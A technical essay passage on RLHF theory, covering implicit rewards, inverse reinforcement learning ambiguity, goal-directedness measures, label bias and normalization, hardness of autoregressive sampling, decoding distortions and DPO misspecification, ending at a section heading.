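The policy also doesn't show how responses to different prompts compare. Suppose β is 1, and every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. The reference model gets an easy question right 99% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. If training reaches the target, the correct answer has an implicit reward of 0.01 on the easy question and 0.98 on the hard one, though both got the same reward. The gap comes from the reference model's lower accuracy on the hard question, so it doesn't measure how much anyone values the answers.

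People usually think of a utility function as a single ranking of everything. The KL-penalized optimum gives a separate ranking for each prompt, with no comparison across prompts. An agent that can choose which question to answer does compare questions, but its choice is part of a response to a longer prompt, so the comparison is still within one prompt.

### Why one menu is not a test

The Luce rule fits any single menu because N options have N − 1 free probabilities and N − 1 free utility differences, which leaves nothing to test. If we offer three drinks in pairs, we observe three sets of odds but still have only two free utility differences. If people choose tea over coffee two to one, and coffee over juice two to one, the rule fits only if they also choose tea over juice four to one.

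For a given prompt, a language model always has the same menu, which is every possible response. One can try to shrink the menu by sampling many responses and keeping only two kinds, but this leaves the odds between those two unchanged for any model, so independence of irrelevant alternatives holds by arithmetic.

A real test has to list the options in the prompt and ask the model to choose. But that creates a new prompt, and the formula allows the reward to differ between prompts. To get a prediction, we have to assume that an option keeps its utility when the text around it changes. The KL-penalized objective doesn't guarantee this, so a test of the Luce rule on a language model also tests that assumption.

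### The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and researchers in that field met these problems long before RLHF. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts from two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh described in 2016. First, a reward can be shifted or rescaled, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider harmless because the ranking stays the same. Second, several rewards can explain optimal behaviour in one environment. Observing the agent under every possible set of dynamics would resolve this second ambiguity, but ordinary text offers little of that variety because appending a token always has the same effect.

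Armstrong and Mindermann add a third ambiguity, which arises because the agent may not be optimal. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions, including its biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward. One might hope to exclude such silly explanations by preferring simple ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that survive:

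- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any planner and reward that generate the policy contain enough information to compute it, and building one of the degenerate pairs from the policy takes only a little more code. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language. They also conjecture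 that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with informal arguments.

The implicit reward closely resembles the reward in the second pair, except that it assigns graded values. The assumed planner matters here too. We described the faulty four-response policy as an exact optimizer with an odd reward, but it could equally be a planner that has the intended reward and neglects the first token. Both descriptions give the same four probabilities, so a missed target implies a different utility only if we assume exact optimization.

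The two descriptions can give different predictions for a new case. Suppose the model must choose between Ad and Bc in a single step, with β still 1, a reference that favours neither, and utilities that carry over from the old prompt. Under the odd reward, the model favours Ad by three to two. Under the intended reward, it favours Bc by four to three, because the fault in planning doesn't affect a single-step choice.

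Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions that observation can't supply. For a language model trained with RLHF, the developers' records of the reward, the reference model and the training algorithm can supply some of them, which is an advantage over studying human preferences. For example, a sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' project produced a model that wrote what labelers liked least. Its outputs alone could not show whether it had the opposite reward or had the labelers' reward and a perverse planner, but the code could.

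### Coherence and goals

A similar dispute concerns advanced AI in general. Coherence theorems, the best known of which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that an agent chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if its preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions. One condition is that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some people inferred from these theorems that highly capable AI systems would pursue goals.

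Rohin Shah objected in 2018 with a version of the triviality argument. The research group AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even the output of a program that prints random words is therefore consistent with coherence, though few people would say the program has a goal.

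Replies to Shah tend to accept this logic but dispute its importance. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a LessWrong post, calls the argument technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes such behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues against Shah that coherence arguments do favour it. But a claim about a force concerns how systems change, so it needs facts about how people build and train them, which the theorems alone don't provide. One such fact is that RLHF training raises the probability of responses that score well.

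Whether the utility is only a redescription of the policy depends largely on what the utility is a function of. Suppose someone pays a fee to swap one car for another, then pays again to swap back, and ends up with the original car and less money. No utility that depends only on the car and the money, and rises with money, can explain both payments, but a utility over whole histories can, by rating the history with two swaps highest.

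The reward in RLHF is of the second kind, because it is a function of the response, and a response is the complete sequence of the model's actions. A sequence-level utility therefore has, by definition, the freedom that makes coherence trivial.

### When a utility has content

The best reply to the deflationary view is that some utilities do more than restate the policy's probabilities. Suppose that, with β = 0.5, a reward of 1 for responses under 100 words and 0 for all others accounts for everything training did to a model. This rule predicts how training changed the odds between any two responses to any prompt. The odds of a short response against a long one are e² (about 7.4) times what they were under the reference, while the odds between two short responses are unchanged. Almost any other change to the policy would violate this pattern, so a good fit would be informative.

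If we count the planner and the reference along with the utility, the total can't be much simpler than the policy by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity. The reward, planner and reference together form a program that computes the policy, so the policy's shortest description can't be much longer than that program. For example, the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play fit on a few pages and define perfect play, even though nobody has been able to compute it. The useful comparison is between how much data or computation it takes to learn the reward and how much it takes to learn the policy.

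Swamy and colleagues ask why training with a separate reward model usually works better than fitting the policy directly to comparisons, even though the extra step can only lose information. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if optimization is exact and the available reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the policies' summed log-probabilities. (With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policies.) A reward that only restates a policy is therefore useless as an intermediate step, as the deflationary view would suggest.

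Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They found more support for this than for the other explanations they considered, although their controlled experiments focus on one summarization task. If they are right, the reward used in training substantially constrains the policy, because it excludes most policies. Whether the trained policy's implicit reward reflects the same constraint depends on how close training gets to the target.

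A utility is also more than a redescription of the policy if it predicts new cases. An implicit reward recomputed for each new response always fits, because it is calculated from the probability it is supposed to explain. But a reward fixed in advance, such as a reward model or a rule fitted to other prompts, can make wrong predictions, and the choice between Ad and Bc tests such a reward.

The third condition is that the utility stays roughly the same when a prompt is reworded. The formula allows unrelated rewards for the same answer to two prompts that ask the same question in different words. Some dependence on wording can be reasonable, for instance when one version is a joke. But if the utility changed with every small edit to the prompt, describing it would take as long as listing the model's behaviour, and it would not help predict the model's response to a new prompt.

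### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the predictive condition. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a utility predicts the system's behavior with how well random guessing does.

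For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

π_κ(d|s) = exp(κ E[U|d, s]) / Σ_{d'} exp(κ E[U|d', s])

where κ measures how strongly the agent optimizes U and corresponds to 1/β in RLHF. Using the κ that best predicts the actual policy π, the goal-directedness of a single decision is

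MEG_U(π) = max_κ E_π[ log π_κ(d|s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of options. For several decisions, the differences are added up.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses κ = log 2 and has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure allows negative κ. A mouse that chooses a direction at random scores 0. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because κ is fitted.

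MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its measured goal-directedness fell towards zero, as expected. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal area and used policies that were optimal for it. Goal-directedness towards the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility that best predicted the policy. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did. Even a perfectly trained policy can appear to have a narrower goal than the one used in training.

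MEG is useful only if the utility can't just be a copy of the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a rich enough class of utilities, so measuring a language model against its own text wouldn't be very informative. They avoid this by defining utilities over other variables, such as positions in the grid, and mention penalizing complex utilities as an alternative. For a language model, the utility could be defined over an effect of the text, such as whether a program it writes passes its tests.

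"Measuring Goal-Directedness" doesn't apply MEG to RLHF, but the four-response example shows what MEG would measure if each response is treated as one decision. The reference is uniform, so it is the same as random guessing. The target scores 0.10 on the intended reward, which equals its KL divergence from the reference. The faulty policy scores 0.065 on its own implicit reward, which also equals its divergence, but only 0.032 on the intended reward. The intended reward therefore accounts for about half of the faulty policy's divergence, while the implicit reward accounts for all of it, as any policy's own implicit reward would.

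A high score still applies only to the situations where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they take different first actions and then spend their time in different situations. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might still predict behaviour when the situations change.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there are true goals to find. They argue that a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of it. One of their examples replaces the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does and random movement looks optimal. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, as they partly concede, because the formula gives a score of zero when every action has the same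 utility.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, though they allow that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The networks' outputs would presumably have revealed the task at once, so the experiment is better evidence against this way of reading weights than against goals.

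Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The choice of variables determines which of these goals a measure can detect. Similarly, a reward for politeness and a reward for the word "please" may fit a set of transcripts equally well, and only a prompt that calls for politeness without that word would distinguish them.

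## Whether next-token probabilities can express the sequence-level target

A trained model can have the utility behind the target distribution only if its next-token probabilities can reproduce that distribution. The soft-value formula shows that the right probabilities always exist, but a real network has to compute them from the text so far, with limited parameters and limited computation per token. Research on older tagging models suggests one reason it might fail, and complexity theory suggests another.

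### Label bias

The comparison between local and global normalization began with programs that label a given sequence, for example by marking each word of a sentence as a noun or a verb. In *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira described a weakness of models that read the input from left to right and normalize at every step. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state must sum to one, so all the probability that reaches the state passes to its successors, however badly they fit the next piece of input. They named this label bias. Léon Bottou had described the underlying "conservation of score mass" in 1991.

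Their example is a model that distinguishes "rib" from "rob". After the letter r, the model splits its probability between a path for each word, and each path has only one way to continue. If the next input letter is i, the path for "rob" should become less likely. But normalization gives a single continuation a probability of 1 whatever the letter is, so both paths stay about equally likely. If "rob" was slightly more common in the training data, the model answers "rob" every time, even when the input is "rib". A conditional random field avoids this by adding scores along the whole path and normalizing once, so a letter that fits a path badly can lower that path's total.

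Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, turned the example into a proof, which they trace to Smith and Johnson in 2007. Suppose the input "a b c" should get the tags A B C, and "a b e" the tags A D E, so the right tag for b depends on the next letter. A locally normalized model that conditions only on the input up to the current letter has to divide its probability between B and D before that next letter is available. Its probabilities of tagging the two inputs correctly can therefore add up to at most 1. A globally normalized model with the same restriction can bring both close to 1, because the score of the last tag can rule out a whole tag sequence.

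The local model can solve this example if it sees one letter ahead, but for any fixed amount of look-ahead, repeating the b enough times produces an example it can't solve. Only access to the entire input removes the limit. In experiments on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), Andor and colleagues found that a global model without look-ahead was almost as accurate as their best model, while a local model without look-ahead was more than 10 percentage points less accurate.

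### Text generation with the whole prompt in view

A language model receives the whole prompt before it generates the first token. It generates the later tokens itself, so no new input can reveal that an earlier choice was wrong. The first token's probability depends on possible continuations through the soft value, but the soft value is a function of the prompt and the text so far. The proof by Andor and colleagues therefore doesn't apply. The four-response shortcut, which reweights only the last token, shows label bias only because it uses the wrong first-token probabilities when the right ones are available.

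The limit applies again if the context window is too short to hold the whole prompt and response, or if text arrives from outside partway through. As an example of the second case, suppose an agent has to guess the result of a fair coin toss before a tool reveals it, with a reward of log 3 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. Applying the target formula to complete transcripts, including the tool output, gives right guesses a probability of 3/4, but no policy can guess right more than half the time. The formula changes the probabilities of the coin toss as well as the guess, while the agent's next-token probabilities affect only the guess.

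### Equal expressiveness and unequal training

Two models that can represent the same distributions may still train differently. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) tested this on German-to-English translation and a tagging task with 1,284 grammatical labels. One version of the tagger received only the input so far, while the other version and the translation model received the whole sentence.

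They trained each model to do well under beam search, starting from one of two pretrained models. One had ordinary pretraining, and the other was pretrained with an extra penalty that kept the softmax denominators close to 1, so that its raw scores were a better starting point for a globally normalized model. The table gives tagging accuracy in percent and translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

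| Starting point and normalization | Tagging, input so far | Tagging, whole sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, local | 83.90 | 93.76 | 29.28 |
| Ordinary, global | 83.93 | 93.73 | 26.24 |
| Extra penalty, local | 83.35 | 92.78 | 27.71 |
| Extra penalty, global | 85.50 | 92.63 | 29.27 |

Seeing the whole sentence improved tagging by 7 to 10 points, whereas global normalization added at most about 2, and only when the tagger saw only part of the input. This fits the theory, but the translation results are less expected. With the second starting point, the global model scored 1.56 higher than the local one, although both could represent the same distributions.

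Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to a second kind of label bias, which arises because beam search keeps only a few partial outputs. In a locally normalized model, the continuations of a bad partial output still have probabilities that sum to one, so some of them score well enough to push continuations of a better one out of the beam. A globally normalized model can give all the bad continuations low scores. Goyal and colleagues conclude that global normalization is more effective when the search is inexact and the output space is large.

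Their table only partly supports this conclusion, since the best local and global models score almost the same (29.28 and 29.27). The advantage depends on the starting point. This kind of label bias also matters less for RLHF, because the model usually samples its responses during training instead of using beam search.

### The cost of converting rewards into logits

If every step sees the full prompt and the text so far, the remaining obstacle is computation. Let V be the vocabulary size and T the maximum response length. According to Blondel and colleagues, converting logits into sequence-level scores takes on the order of VT operations, and the reverse conversion takes on the order of V^T. The reverse takes more because it needs the value of every text the model could write, while the first conversion needs only one softmax denominator for each token of a response. With a vocabulary of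 8 tokens and a maximum length of 4, VT is 32 and V^T is 4,096. Swapping those two numbers leaves VT at 32 but raises V^T to 65,536.

The higher figure is for the general method, and some rewards need much less computation. If the total score of a sequence is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbouring labels, as in the simplest conditional random fields, then the partition function is one entry in a product of matrices, with roughly one matrix for each position. Lafferty and colleagues use this to normalize over all label sequences with computation that grows only in proportion to the length.

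A language model's reference distribution doesn't have this structure, because each token depends on everything before it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of length T ends in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, the network's output for the last position would give this probability, but an autoregressive model requires a sum over roughly V^T sequences. A learned reward doesn't generally split into simple terms either, because it is a neural network that scores whole texts.

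### How errors in the logits add up

A network doesn't have to carry out this conversion. It can learn to predict the right logits, with some error. Let ε be the largest error in any logit, over all texts that could follow the prompt. Blondel and colleagues prove that

KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ 2Tε

and that the same bound holds for KL(π* ‖ π). The proof first considers a single token. If no logit is off by more than ε, the logarithm of the softmax denominator is off by at most ε too, so the error in a log-probability is at most 2ε. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token, and there are at most T of those.

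For a response of 500 tokens and a logit error of 0.01, the bound is 10 nats, which is as far as Ziegler and colleagues let some of their policies move from the reference during training. For small errors, however, the bound is far too loose. The divergence between two softmaxes whose logits differ by at most ε is at most ε²/2 at each token, or 0.025 nats over the same response. Small errors at each token therefore don't build up into a large error for the response.

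Getting the errors that small may be harder. The exact logits contain the soft value divided by β, so at β = 0.1, a logit error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of only 0.001 in the soft value. A smaller β gives the reward more influence but requires a more accurate forecast of how each partial response will turn out.

Blondel and colleagues also show that, for any ε > 0, there is a Transformer that sees only earlier tokens and approximates the right logits with error at most ε on every text up to the maximum length. They rely on a 2025 theorem by Furuya and colleagues, which requires the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token) to grow with the vocabulary. For comparison, GPT-2 small represents 50,257 possible tokens with vectors of 768 numbers. The result shows that a suitable network exists, but gives no practical limit on its size and no method for finding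 it.

The experiments testing this theory used tiny models with vocabularies of 8 and 4 tokens, for which a computer can list every sequence. One network had 3,633 parameters and the other 76,609. For each target distribution, the experiments compared an energy-based model, which took complete sequences as input, with a next-token model, which took only earlier tokens. The two models reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed very close throughout training. When nearly all the probability was on one sequence, the KL divergence still went to zero, but the learned logits did not converge to the exact ones, because many different logits then give almost the same probabilities.

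These experiments show that conditioning only on earlier tokens is not a handicap at small scale. But the larger network had more parameters than there were sequences, so the experiments can't show how the required network size grows with sequence length. The models also learned from the target's exact probabilities, whereas RLHF provides only the rewards of responses the model samples.

### A reward that is easy to check and hard to anticipate

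Suppose the prompt is a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and the response is a string of n bits that sets each variable to true (1) or false (0). The reward is 1 if the string satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. A computer can check a string almost instantly. Let the reference choose every bit at random, and write w for exp(1/β). If N strings satisfy the formula and N_1 of them begin with 1, the target's first-bit probability is

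π*(first bit is 1) = (2^(n−1) + (w − 1) N_1) / (2^n + (w − 1) N)

So the exact probability of the first bit depends on how many strings satisfy the formula. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, give a four-variable example in which "A1 or not A2 or A3" and "A1 or not A4" must both be true. All eight strings with A1 true satisfy it, and so do three of the eight with A1 false. The first bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.1. One can count the solutions by hand for four variables, but 100 variables give about 10^30 strings, and no known method counts the solutions quickly for every formula.

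A single exact probability can reveal the answer to a hard problem. Given any formula F, we can add a new variable as the first bit and reward a string only if that bit is 1 and the rest satisfies F. If F has no solution, the first bit is 1 with probability exactly one half. If F has a solution, the probability is higher. A network that always computed this probability exactly could therefore decide whether any given formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but, most computer scientists believe, hard to find.

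Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They consider models that compute each next-token probability in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. For some distributions, the unnormalized scores are easy to compute, but no such model can match the next-token probabilities unless its number of parameters grows faster than any power of the length. The proof assumes that a polynomial amount of precomputed information can't make problems like satisfiability easy, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. More training data or computation doesn't help, because the theorem covers every setting of the parameters. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) summarizes the result as showing that even approximating these probabilities can be hard.

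A similar theorem covers hard filters, such as the rule that a dialogue system must never curse. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers filtering an efficient language model's outputs with an efficient yes-or-no check. If P ≠ NP, then for some choices of model and check, no efficient autoregressive model can generate all the outputs that pass and no others. The formula example shows why, since a model that can write every passing string and no failing one must compute at each bit whether a solution remains possible.

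### How much the hardness results matter for RLHF

These are worst-case results, and the KL penalty makes them matter much less in practice. Suppose the formula with 100 variables has just one solution and β is 0.1. The target makes that solution about 22,000 times as probable as the reference does, but its probability is still only roughly 2 in 10^26. A model that chose every bit at random would match the target almost perfectly. The exact first-bit probability is hard to compute, but it differs from one half by far too little for anyone to observe.

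More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, rejection sampling from the reference needs at most exp(1/β) attempts on average for each draw from the target, however long the response is. This bound is about 22,000 attempts at β = 0.1, about 500 million at β = 0.05, and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. So when β is fixed and the reward is bounded, hardness that grows with length can't rule out approximate sampling. It matters when the penalty is very weak, when the range of rewards grows with length, or when the reward is a hard filter.

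A network that computes each token in a single forward pass can't sample thousands of continuations first, so for ordinary text it has to rely on training to identify promising openings. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* describes a compromise in which a Transformer takes continuations sampled from a simpler model as input before it predicts the next word. Those samples contain the kind of information that the soft value summarizes, but the Transformer is trained to predict the next word and doesn't compute a soft value.

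### What written reasoning changes

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This gives them more computation before they produce the first token of the answer. It also lets them work in a different order from that of the finished text.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example with texts that state a number and then its prime factors, such as "The prime factors of 77 are 7 and 11". A program that can work in any order produces such texts easily by choosing two primes and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first, and then finding the factors is hard. If factoring large numbers is as hard as people generally assume, every efficient autoregressive model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution once the numbers are long enough. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions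 and 1 for distributions with no overlap.)

A model that writes hidden reasoning can choose the primes and multiply them there, then write the sentence in its usual order. But if the prompt already contains the number, the model has to factor it, which is as hard as before. Reasoning therefore removes limits that come from the order of the text. It also lets the model solve problems that take a feasible number of written steps, but it can't make every problem with an easily checked answer feasible.

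A model with hidden reasoning is what Lin and colleagues call a latent-variable model. They show that the possible outputs of such a model can, in principle, form any set of strings with efficiently checkable proofs of membership. But these models can't score answers efficiently, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. Running the trained and reference models over an answer alone therefore doesn't give its implicit reward, although one can still compute the log-ratio for an answer together with one piece of reasoning. Blondel and colleagues leave the effect of such "thinking traces" on expressiveness to future work.

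If the reward depends only on the answer, the target itself keeps a simple form. By the formula for sets of responses, the target probability of an answer is its total reference probability, over all reasoning, multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z. For example, if the reference model reaches the correct answer 20% of the time, β is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target answers correctly 65% of the time. Every piece of reasoning that ends in the correct answer becomes 3.2 times as probable, whether or not its steps are sound. Apart from what the reference model contributes, the utility therefore depends only on the answer.

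### Temperature for tokens and for whole responses

A model that matches the target exactly can still produce a different distribution in use, because most systems adjust the probabilities during generation. The most common adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a constant. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and then renormalizes at that step, which differs from squaring the probabilities of complete responses and normalizing once.

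In the four-response example at β = 1, the target assigns probability 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. Squaring and renormalizing these next-token probabilities changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. The same operation changes the probabilities of c and d after A from 1/4 and 3/4 to 0.1 and 0.9, and leaves them equal after B. The response Ad therefore gets probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If we instead square the four response probabilities, they are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 16 : 16, and renormalizing gives Ad 9/42, or about 0.214. The table shows both results, together with two ways of forbidding Ad.

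| Response | Target | Squared as a whole | Squared token by token | Ad forbidden, exact | Ad forbidden, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Ad | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| Bc | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Bd | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.333 |

Because the reference is uniform here, squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing gives exactly the target for half the original β. The reward gap of 0.29 between Bc and Ad then becomes log-odds of 0.58. Squaring the next-token probabilities and renormalizing at each token gives log-odds of 0.80 instead, and no value of β would produce both that figure and the other odds. If the reference isn't uniform, squaring whole-response probabilities also squares the reference probabilities, so the result differs from halving β.

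The difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two openings. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same response, while the second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten different responses, each with an overall probability of 0.06. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing gives the first opening a probability of 0.82. Squaring and renormalizing token by token gives it 0.31. At a temperature of zero, the token-level method picks the more probable second opening and produces a response with a probability of 0.06, although the most probable response has a probability of 0.4.

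The better version depends on what the ten responses are. If they are ten wordings of the same answer, the model gives that answer 60% of the time, and the token-level method sensibly favours it, while whole-response squaring penalizes it for having many wordings. But anyone who infers a model's sequence-level preferences from low-temperature text has to allow for this difference, because the most frequent outputs may not be the most probable responses.

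Whole-response temperature is also harder to apply. At temperature 1/2, the correct first-token probability depends on the sum of squared probabilities over all continuations, so computing it again requires information about later tokens. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes more generally that a model's next-token probabilities can be easy to compute even when it is hard to find its most probable response or to condition exactly on a property of the whole response.

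### Constraints during generation

Grammar-constrained decoding, often used when output must follow a fixed format such as valid code, blocks every token that would break the rules and renormalizes the probabilities of the rest. The last two columns of the table show how this can distort the distribution. Exact conditioning removes Ad and rescales the other three responses, so Ac gets 1/9. Token-by-token blocking leaves the probability of A at 1/3, and only c is allowed after A, so Ac gets the whole 1/3. This makes the worst response three times as probable as it should be, tied with the best two.

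This is the label bias of the "rib" and "rob" example, where the only exit gets all the probability of its path. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) describes the same tendency in models that translate sentences into formal code. When a step allows fewer actions, each typically gets a higher probability, so a locally normalized model is biased towards choices that leave few options later. The paper's model is globally normalized instead, and its training starts from the parameters of a locally normalized model.

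Cutting off improbable tokens has a similar effect. If we drop every token with a probability below 0.3 in the four-response example, c disappears after A, and Ad rises from 1/4 to 1/3, the same as each of the two B responses. Removing Ac from the full list and rescaling once would raise Ad only to 3/11, or about 0.27. Kempton and Burrell (2025) study this kind of discrepancy, which they call local normalization distortion.

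### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

The exact correction for a constraint multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model's continuation would satisfy the constraint. In the example with Ad forbidden, this chance is 1/4 after A and 1 after B. The weights for the first token become 1/3 × 1/4 and 2/3 × 1, which after normalizing give A the correct probability of 1/9. This chance has the same role as exp(V/β) in the formula for the target. For long texts, one can only estimate it.

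Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a population of drafts. Suppose that after the first token, 300 of 900 drafts begin with A and 600 begin with B. If the program weights each A draft by 1/4 and each B draft by 1, then resamples in proportion to the weights, about 100 of the next 900 drafts begin with A, which matches the target. The "twisted" version, which Blondel and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, uses a learned estimate of future success for these weights. An inaccurate estimate wastes drafts, but final weights based on the complete responses can still correct the distribution if enough varied drafts survive.

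Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly proposes a replacement for a complete response and accepts it with a probability that depends only on the ratio of the two responses' scores, so the partition function cancels. For example, to sample from the squared distribution, one can draw proposals from the original model and accept a less probable response with a probability equal to its original probability divided by that of the current response. A proposed move from Bc to Ad would be accepted three times in four. Karan and Du (2025) study sampling from such power distributions, in which the exponent applies to the probability of the whole response.

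These samplers are slow. Blondel and colleagues note that they are hard to run in parallel and that in practice people stop them before they converge, so the samples are not truly independent draws from the target. Reinforcement learning instead does most of the computation during training. If it succeeds, the network's ordinary next-token probabilities already include the look-ahead, and drawing a response takes one pass through the network per token.

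## Whether training brings the policy to the target

Even if a network can represent the target distribution, training may not reach it. Exactly maximizing the KL-penalized objective would produce the target, but DPO minimizes a different loss, and online methods such as PPO follow estimates of the objective's gradient. In some common implementations, those estimates are actually of the gradient of a different objective, which has a different optimum.

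### DPO with a limited network

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if there are unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses and the network can give responses any probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the network is more limited, DPO selects the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted choices are closest to people's choices. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the data. If the network can express the true reward, every divergence can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared.

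The paper's example has one prompt and three responses, a1, a2 and a3, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability 1/3. Raising θ is the only way to make a1 more probable relative to a3, but it also makes a2, the best response, less probable.

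Let β be 1. The implicit reward of a1 then exceeds that of a3 by θ, and the true gap is 1, so comparisons of a1 with a3 favour θ = 1. Comparisons of a1 with a2 favour θ = −0.5, and comparisons of a2 with a3 favour θ = −2. DPO has to balance the three:

| Policy | θ | a1 | a2 | a3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
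| DPO, a1–a3 ten times as common as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Best KL-penalized policy of this form | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

In the third row, DPO has reversed the preference between the two best responses and lowered the average reward below that of the untrained model. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once a1–a3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons, even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and are unlimited in number. RLHF with an accurate reward and exact optimization can't lower the average reward, because staying at the reference is always an option and has zero KL penalty.

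Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training. A penalty confines these numbers to changes that would not move the KL-penalized optimum when β is large. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5/β regardless of the pair counts, which is the correct answer for large β. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

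Limited capacity may not explain that large difference. The toy policy has too few parameters to fit three responses, but a real network typically has far more parameters than its training data has comparisons, as Gopalan and colleagues note. It can therefore probably fit almost any rewards on the responses in the data. The responses that nobody compared may be the more serious problem.

### Different policies with the same loss

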